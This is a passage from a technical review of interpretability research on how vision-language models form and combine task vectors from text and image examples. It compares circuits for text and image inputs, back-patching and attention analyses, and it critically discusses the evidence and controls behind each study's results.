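| Size, material | 0.59 ± 0.17 | 0.51 ± 0.13 | 0.49 ± 0.12 | 0.38 ± 0.06 |
| Position, material | 0.65 ± 0.15 | 0.60 ± 0.12 | 0.61 ± 0.11 | 0.40 ± 0.06 |
| Colour, position | 0.67 ± 0.18 | 0.63 ± 0.14 | 0.65 ± 0.12 | 0.43 ± 0.07 |

The averages over all ten pairs are 0.67 for the sum, 0.69 for the direct vector and 0.39 for the random sum. The sum scores higher than the direct vector on five pairs and lower on the other five. In this model, adding the right vectors works about as well as extracting a vector for the combined task, and much better than adding random ones.

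The results for single pairs are much less certain. The 0.76 ± 0.34 for shape and colour could come from three runs with accuracies of 0.96, 0.96 and 0.36. Such a vector would usually work but sometimes fail badly, depending on the examples. Colour and material is the only pair for which the summed vector has both high accuracy and a small spread.

The experiments with summed vectors also lack some useful controls. If most answers are "yes", a vector that makes the model always answer "yes" would score well without conveying either attribute. One attribute vector might also be enough alone, or might work when added twice, as Davidson and colleagues sometimes found for function vectors in text-only models.

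### Three attributes and two other models

Adding three vectors worked in some cases as well:

| Attributes | Direct vector | Sum | Random sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, size, material | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Shape, colour, size | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Shape, material, position | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.43 |
| Shape, colour, position | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.37 |

The two combinations without position score at least 0.90, and the two that include position score much lower. Position may combine less easily with the other attributes because it describes where an object is, while they describe the object itself. The random sums score higher than they did for pairs, partly because any three of the five attributes include at least one of the correct three.

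On GQA photographs, the sum scored 0.62 to 0.69 in IDEFICS-8B, slightly above the direct vector on all three pairs, while random sums scored 0.21 to 0.37. The sum scored similarly in LLaVA-1.5 (0.61 to 0.69) and Qwen2-VL (0.58 to 0.62).

On CLEVR, however, both models did badly. Across the five pairs Shi and colleagues report for them, the sum scored 0.14 to 0.27 in LLaVA-1.5 and 0.18 to 0.25 in Qwen2-VL, no better than random sums in IDEFICS-8B. The direct vectors worked much better in Qwen2-VL, scoring 0.35 to 0.90, so its low scores come from the addition rather than from the lack of a task vector. Yet the sum is more similar to the direct vector in these two models (0.85 to 0.90) than in IDEFICS-8B, so high cosine similarity is poor evidence that two vectors have the same effect.

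The results for LLaVA-1.5 also suggest that a constant answer can score well on some tests. Its direct vectors score 0.95 on size and position and 0.81 on shape and position, with no variation between seeds, most likely because the vectors make the model give the same answer to every query. If so, a constant answer would score 0.95 on size and position for any of the models, since they all received the same 200 test queries for each task. The sum's score of 0.56 in IDEFICS-8B would then be no evidence of success.

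To compare the mechanisms, Shi and colleagues switched off one head at a time and measured how the model's output changed. They ranked the heads by how much the added vector altered this effect. Seven of the top ten heads were the same for the sum and the direct vector. This fits the idea that both vectors act through similar parts of the network. However, some of the overlap could come from the part the vectors have in common, and there is no overlap figure for random sums.

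They also compared the hidden states of individual words. The hidden states of a word such as "red" had a similarity of about 0.9 between one-attribute and two-attribute prompts, compared with about 0.3 for mismatched words. They interpret this as evidence that a combined task is a superposition of simpler ones. But the same word starts from the same embedding in both prompts, so its hidden states would probably be similar whether or not task vectors combine by addition.

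The study tests whether task vectors exist and can be combined in VLMs, but all its vectors come from examples that pair an image with text. It therefore leaves open whether a colour vector from written descriptions could be added to a material vector from images. This should work, at least in IDEFICS-8B, if text and image examples do lead to the same vectors.

### Splitting a task between two vectors

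Ding and colleagues provide newer evidence on whether one vector is enough, though they train their vectors instead of extracting them. Their method, STAVE, adds two vectors to the input embeddings before the first layer. It adds one to the last token and the words that introduce the answer, which they call the readout tokens, and the other to most of the remaining tokens, including the question and the image. The two vectors contain 8,192 numbers in total in Idefics2, and training adjusts them to make the correct answers more probable.

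With 1,000 training examples, Idefics2 scored 73.4% on VQAv2 and 61.0% on OK-VQA, compared with 67.4% and 57.4% when given eight examples in the prompt. Using one vector for all the tokens worked less well. Ding and colleagues explain that such a vector spreads its effect over many tokens that have little influence on the answer. For small changes, if only 2 of 128 tokens matter, the shared vector achieves only √(2/128) = 12.5% of the improvement from applying the same total strength to those two tokens alone. This argument doesn't apply to Luo and colleagues' patch, which affects a single token.

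Without either vector, the model often ranks the correct answer first among the task's possible answers but outputs something else. The readout vector alone makes the model answer in the expected form. With the other vector alone, the model ranks the correct answer first more often but rarely outputs it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the vectors mainly bring out answers the model already has. This could also explain some gains from extracted task vectors, especially in tests where the model scores near zero without examples because it doesn't give the right kind of answer.

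Ding and colleagues also tried one vector for the text tokens and another for the image tokens, but this worked less well than separating the readout tokens from the rest. The result concerns which tokens should receive a vector. It does not show whether a task has the same representation when learned from text as when learned from images, because they never train a vector on one modality and test it on the other.

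## Where the processing of text and images differs

A VLM could form the same task vector from text and images but process the two very differently before and after forming it. Most VLMs answer questions about a text more accurately than the same questions about an image. To find the cause, several groups have given models equivalent problems as text and as images and examined what happens inside the models.

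### The same question about a text and an image

In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) compared the circuits that VLMs use for text and for images. A circuit is a small set of connected components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. Here, a component is one attention head or one feedforward neuron at one token position.

Their five tasks each have a text version and an image version with the same information:

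- **Counting:** how many bananas there are in a list of words or in a picture.
- **Arithmetic:** the result of a calculation, typed in the prompt or shown in an image.
- **Ordering:** the colour of, say, the third object from the left in a scene.
- **Factual recall:** for example, which sport an athlete plays, given a name or a photograph.
- **Sentiment:** whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

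The three models, Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B, usually did better on text than on images. Gemma 3, for example, scored 89.3% on counting words and 73.4% on counting objects in pictures. Pixtral did better with images on two tasks, counting (66.1% in pictures and 49.3% in lists) and, by a small margin, ordering.

To find a circuit, the researchers pair each prompt with another from the same task that has a different answer. For example, they might pair a photograph of a basketball player with one of a tennis player. They then estimate how far the model would move from the first answer towards the second if one component gave the output it produces for the second prompt. Testing every component separately would take too long, so they estimate all the effects at once from gradients. They use these estimates to rank the components and choose the smallest circuit with a faithfulness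 above 80%.

Faithfulness measures how much of the model's performance the circuit preserves:

F = (d(circuit) − d(none)) / (d(all) − d(none))

Here d is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the second prompt's answer. d(all) is the value of d in the intact model. d(none) is the value when every component takes its output from the second prompt, and d(circuit) is the value when only the components outside the circuit do. If d(all) = 5, d(none) = −5 and d(circuit) = 3, the faithfulness is (3 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.8.

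On average, the circuits contain 7% of the components for text and 15% for images. Nikankin and colleagues expected the image circuits to be larger because an image takes up more tokens and they count the same attention head at two positions as two components.

### Different components, similar functions

The researchers split each prompt into the data (the text or image), the question and the last token, where the model generates its answer. For each part, they divide the number of components shared by both circuits by the number found in at least one. They rescale the result so that random circuits of the same sizes would score 0% and identical circuits 100%.

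| Part of the prompt | Overlap between circuits | Faithfulness after exchanging components |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Near 0% | No better than with random components |
| Question | 12% | Almost unchanged |
| Last token | 38% | Almost unchanged |

The average overlap is 18%, but this measure makes the circuits look more separate than they are. Leaving aside the correction for chance, two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 38% share about 55% of their components. Unequal sizes lower the score further. A text circuit of 20 components entirely within an image circuit of 80 would have an overlap of only 25%. But neither effect can explain the near-zero overlap for the data, where the researchers ignored positions and compared only heads and neurons.

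The last column comes from exchanging components between the text and image circuits. For the text version, Nikankin and colleagues kept the text circuit for the data and the last token, but used the image circuit's components for the question. They also did the reverse, and repeated both exchanges for the data and for the last token. The results suggest that different components can do the same job at the question and at the last token, while the model processes the data in ways specific to text or images.

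This exchange differs from cross-modal patching because the researchers change which components stay active, and those components still process the original prompt. No information from an image enters the run when the image circuit's components take over part of the text version. The result therefore shows redundancy within the model rather than transfer between modalities.

The method is also likely to miss components that represent only the task. It estimates a component's effect from the difference between its outputs on two paired prompts. In factual recall, both prompts contain the same question, for example about an athlete's sport. A component that represents only "name the sport" has the same output on both, so its score is zero and it is left out of the circuit. Replacing its output later also has no effect. The circuits therefore describe how the model gets from the athlete to the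 sport, but omit much of what makes it answer with a sport. The same applies to arithmetic and sentiment, where the question never changes.

So the low overlap doesn't count against a shared task vector, but it doesn't support one either, because every prompt specifies the task in the same way, with a written question. The overlap is highest at the last token, where researchers usually read task vectors, but Nikankin and colleagues attribute this to the components' shared role in producing the same answers.

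Gemma 3 and Qwen2-VL both have largely separate circuits for text and images, although Nikankin and colleagues describe Gemma 3's language model as trained on images from the start and Qwen2-VL's as starting from text-only weights. The separation therefore doesn't seem to depend on adding vision to a finished language model.

### Moving image representations to earlier layers

Since the main difference lies in the data, Nikankin and colleagues measured how closely image tokens resemble the tokens of the matching text. For each image token, they took the highest cosine similarity to any text token at the same layer. The average of these values rises slowly through the network. By the time the image tokens are most similar to text, most of the information from the image has already reached the tokens later in the sequence. In Luo and colleagues' map of inputs, the hidden states of flags and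 country names also grouped by modality.

If this similarity develops too late in the model, using the later representations in earlier layers should help. The researchers ran the model on an image, saved the hidden states of the image tokens at a later layer, and inserted them at an earlier layer in a second run. This method, called back-patching, raised accuracy on images by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the accuracy gap between images and text.

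The largest gain was 17.8 points, for Pixtral on sentiment. Without it, the average gain would be about 3.7 points. Factual recall improved by only 0.3 to 2.4 points, even though Pixtral scores 83.4% when given names and only 45.0% when given photographs. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that recognising a person or landmark may require better processing at the question tokens as well.

Back-patching also passes the image tokens through some layers twice, so the extra computation might help by itself. To test this, the researchers back-patched the text prompts too, and text gained less than images in about 79% of cases. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL and Gemma 3, however, text usually gained more. Back-patching repeatedly generally reduced accuracy, which also counts against extra computation as the main cause.

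The method also worked on ordinary questions about photographs, raising accuracy on 3,000 questions from VQAv2 by 3.2 to 4.6 points in the three models. But all these gains are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers tried many combinations of layers and reported the best one for each task, apparently without a separate set of test prompts. The best combinations also vary a lot. In Gemma 3, counting improved most when the researchers moved hidden states from around layer 36 to around layer 5, while ordering improved most with a move from layer 34 to layer 24.

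### The same rule from text and image examples

Nikankin and colleagues' models could read the task in the question, whereas the models in Wang and Li's experiment had to infer it from examples. Each problem contains a group of objects with one odd colour and one odd shape. The answer is the odd colour under one rule and the odd shape under the other, and only the examples indicate which rule applies. In the text version, a sentence describes the objects, and in the image version, a picture shows them. The examples and the query are always in the same modality.

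| Model | Text, no examples | Text, 4 examples | Images, no examples | Images, 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.8 | 88.4 | 45.2 | 63.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 50.0 | 80.5 | 43.6 | 76.1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.4 | 91.4 | 44.6 | 72.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 50.0 | 89.7 | 48.0 | 78.8 |

A model that finds both odd features but has to guess the rule would be right half the time. Without examples, most scores are a little below that, and they are similar for text and images, so the models don't seem to have much more trouble finding the odd features in images. The large difference appears only with examples. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, four examples raise the score by 49.6 points for text and 18.4 points for images.

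The gap is smaller in the larger model of each family. In Qwen2.5-VL, it falls from 24.8 points in the 7B model to 4.3 in the 32B model, partly because the 32B model does worse on text. The 24.8-point figure is also uncertain. Elsewhere in the paper, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scores 69.1 with four image examples on what appears to be the same task, which would reduce the gap to 19.3 points. Wang and Li don't explain the discrepancy.

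The model makes two kinds of error more often with images than with text. It may apply the wrong rule, for example answering "star" when the examples show that the answer should be a colour, or it may apply the right rule to the wrong object.

A model could infer the rule from the written answers alone, without using the example images. If the answers are "green", "red", "blue" and "gray", the next answer must be a colour. Better accuracy with image examples therefore does not prove that a model learned from the images. This also makes wrong-rule errors more surprising, because a model that answers "star" after four colour words has failed to use even the text in its examples. One possible reason for these errors is that images place many more tokens between the answers and the query than sentences do.

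### Constructing a task mapping and transferring it

Wang and Li divide learning from examples into two steps. The model first constructs a task mapping by working out from the examples how a question leads to its answer. It then transfers the mapping by applying it to the query. Wang and Li looked for both steps in the models' attention.

To study how the models construct the mapping, Wang and Li measured how strongly the answer token in each example attends to different regions of its image. This attention concentrates on the object with the correct odd feature in the middle layers, then spreads out again in later layers. The same peak appears whether or not the model answers the query correctly, so Wang and Li conclude that the models can construct the mapping even when they fail to use it.

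This is weak evidence that the model has constructed a rule. The answer names a visible property of the odd object, so the token "gray" might attend to a grey object only because the word matches its colour. That could happen even if the model doesn't represent grey as the odd colour or the task as one about colours.

To study transfer, Wang and Li measured attention from the last token of the query to the example answers and the relevant parts of the example images. This attention is close to zero in the middle layers and rises sharply only near the end. It was about 0.0001 in layers 10 to 20 of Gemma-3-12B and about 0.001 from layer 29, on 50 questions about more realistic images. They argue that by the time the last token attends to the examples, the model no longer represents the mapping reliably, so the answer depends mostly on what stands out in the query image.

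The late attention is easier to establish than the loss of the mapping. Information that the answer tokens gathered in the middle layers can remain in their hidden states after their attention shifts. Low attention in the middle layers doesn't rule out transfer there either. Wang and Li find that only a few heads attend noticeably to the examples, but a few may be enough, as they are for function vectors.

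Wang and Li also tested whether attention to the images matters causally. They replaced the models' attention over image tokens with a uniform distribution, so every part of a picture received the same weight.

| Model | No examples | 4 image examples | 4 image examples, uniform attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 45.2 | 69.1 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 43.6 | 78.5 | 52.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 44.6 | 72.9 | 50.6 |
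| Gemma-3-27B | 48.0 | 78.6 | 0.0 |

Making attention to image tokens uniform removed most of the benefit from examples in three models. Wang and Li take this as evidence that precise attention to the example images is necessary. But they describe the change as applying to image tokens in general, and uniform attention would also make the odd object in the query image harder to find. Gemma-3-27B scored 0.0, far below its score without examples, so the change must have damaged more than its use of examples. A better test would make attention uniform only in the example images.

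Finally, Wang and Li tried to correct the transfer. Their method finds the layer where the example answers attend most narrowly to their images, then strengthens the last token's attention to those image regions in later layers. The main text describes adding the earlier attention to the later attention, but according to the appendix, this worked less well, so they instead multiplied the attention to the selected image tokens, usually by 2.

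With four examples, the correction raised accuracy by 0 to 1.1 points across four models and four datasets. Three of the datasets have 290 test queries each, so one point is about three queries. The largest reported gain was 1.4 points, for Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a single example. The correction roughly doubles the time per query, because finding the right layer takes about as long as answering.

These small gains are weak evidence for the claim that failed transfer is the main bottleneck, since the gap between text and images is as large as 25 points. They don't refute the claim either, because the method directs the last token back to objects in the example pictures, while the rule may be in the hidden states of the written answers. Wang and Li infer the mapping from attention and never patch a task vector. Patching one into the last token would test the claim more directly, and Luo and colleagues'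 large gains from patching text examples suggest that patching might work here too.

### Do VLMs use the example images at all?

*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (October 2025) gives reason to doubt that VLMs make much use of the images in their examples. The study tested seven VLMs with 4 to 9 billion parameters on captioning photographs. For each query, the researchers chose examples with similar images, then replaced those images with black ones and kept the captions. Most models wrote captions of about the same quality as before, and two versions of InstructBLIP improved on two of the three datasets.

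Removing the example images completely improved the LLaVA models' performance but made the base version of Idefics2 do much worse, probably because the prompt no longer resembled the mix of images and text in its training data. The black images are therefore the cleaner test, since they preserve the prompt's structure.

However, captioning is a poor test of whether a model can learn from example images. *Mimicking or Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes tasks that the query alone defines, such as captioning, from tasks that make sense only with examples, such as working out which arithmetic operation an unfamiliar symbol stands for. When the query already defines the task, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned anything from the examples, because it may not need them. A VLM can caption photographs without any examples. When the example images resemble the query, their captions also suggest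 what the new caption should contain, so a model can ignore the example images and perform almost as well, whether or not it is able to use them.

*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, from October 2026, describes conditions in which example images clearly matter. The researchers edited pictures to contradict a model's training priors. For instance, a model shown a peacock with three legs may answer "2" when asked how many legs are visible. The in-context examples show other animals with various numbers of legs. The researchers balanced the answers so that the model couldn't score better by repeating a common one.

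With 16 examples, five models of about 30 billion parameters improved by an average of 9.7 to 30.3 points across five tasks. The larger Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on pictures that contradict expectations and 2.9 on ordinary ones. Learning the answer format may not fully explain this difference, because it should have helped with both kinds of picture, but accuracy on the ordinary ones also had less room to rise.

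The researchers also repeated the test with blank example images. The table shows accuracy for Qwen3-VL 32B.

| Task | No examples | 16 examples | 16 examples with blank images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting an animal's legs | 32.1 | 54.4 | 28.4 |
| Naming an animal's colour | 80.3 | 92.2 | 76.2 |
| Naming a traffic sign's shape | 86.4 | 94.5 | 81.5 |

Here the blank images removed the whole gain from the examples. Accuracy fell below the level without examples, perhaps because a blank picture with the answer "3" is misleading. VLMs therefore do not always ignore example images.

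Model size may explain part of the disagreement. On simpler pictures, 32 examples with shuffled answers reduced accuracy from 81.1% to 57.5% for Qwen3-VL 235B, but only from 63.7% to 63.4% for the 2B version. The small model therefore seems to make little use of how images and answers match, which agrees with the captioning results for models of up to 9 billion parameters. Even in large models, examples don't reliably help when the underlying ability is weak, as in counting 8 to 16 shapes.

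Most of these prompts state the question, so the examples don't have to specify the task and may only lead the model to rely on the visible legs instead of what it knows about peacocks. The researchers found that, with examples, attention shifted from image tokens that decode to the animal's name towards tokens that decode to the visible evidence. This shows that a model can use example images, but not that it can infer a new task from them.

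Another set of prompts comes closer to testing task inference. The model has to name the colour of "the target shape", and only the examples reveal that the target is always the circle. Sixteen examples raised Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy from 52.5% to 84.5%. In a similar task, where the model had to name the target's shape and the target was always the red object, accuracy rose only from 61.7% to 64.2%. Results also varied between sets of examples, with standard deviations of almost 20 points. This model can therefore sometimes infer a hidden rule from images, but not reliably.

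Training may be one reason for the weakness. *Watch and Learn* (2026) introduces a training set in which only the examples convey the rule. Fine-tuning several VLMs on it improved their learning from image examples by 8.1 to 18.0 points. The gain was much smaller when the training prompts stated the rule, so the benefit seems to come from having to rely on the examples. The training also improved learning from text-only examples. The two kinds of learning could share some mechanisms, although general practice in following examples might have the same effect.

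### Which findings are compatible

Text and images can lead to a common task summary, with similar hidden states at the last token, through different components, as instructions and examples can. Nikankin and colleagues' results fit this well, since the circuits differ most at the data tokens and least at the last token. The results are harder to reconcile with the stronger idea that a VLM turns an image into something like text at the start and then processes both in the same way.

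A model can also use the examples unreliably even if it forms a common summary from text and images. It may form a good task vector but fail to apply it, or form a poor one because it doesn't recognise the example images. Wang and Li argue for the first explanation, but their attention measurements don't rule out the second. Both may happen, depending on the model and the task.

The findings on timing are harder to reconcile. In Idefics2, a vector from the colon after the last image works when patched in halfway through the network, so that token must have information about the task by then. In Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3, however, Wang and Li find that the last token hardly attends to the examples until much later. A few strong attention heads could account for this, or task information may reach the last token later in these newer models than in Idefics2. Patching vectors from different layers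 of the newer models would show which explanation is right.

The odd-object problem would suit such an experiment if the two rules had the same kind of answer. For example, one rule could be to name the colour of the odd object and the other to name the colour of the rest. The colour words alone would then no longer reveal the rule, and the model would have to relate each answer to its picture. If a vector from image examples made the model apply the right rule to a written query, and a vector from text examples did the same for a picture, the shared summary would have to contain more than the type of answer.
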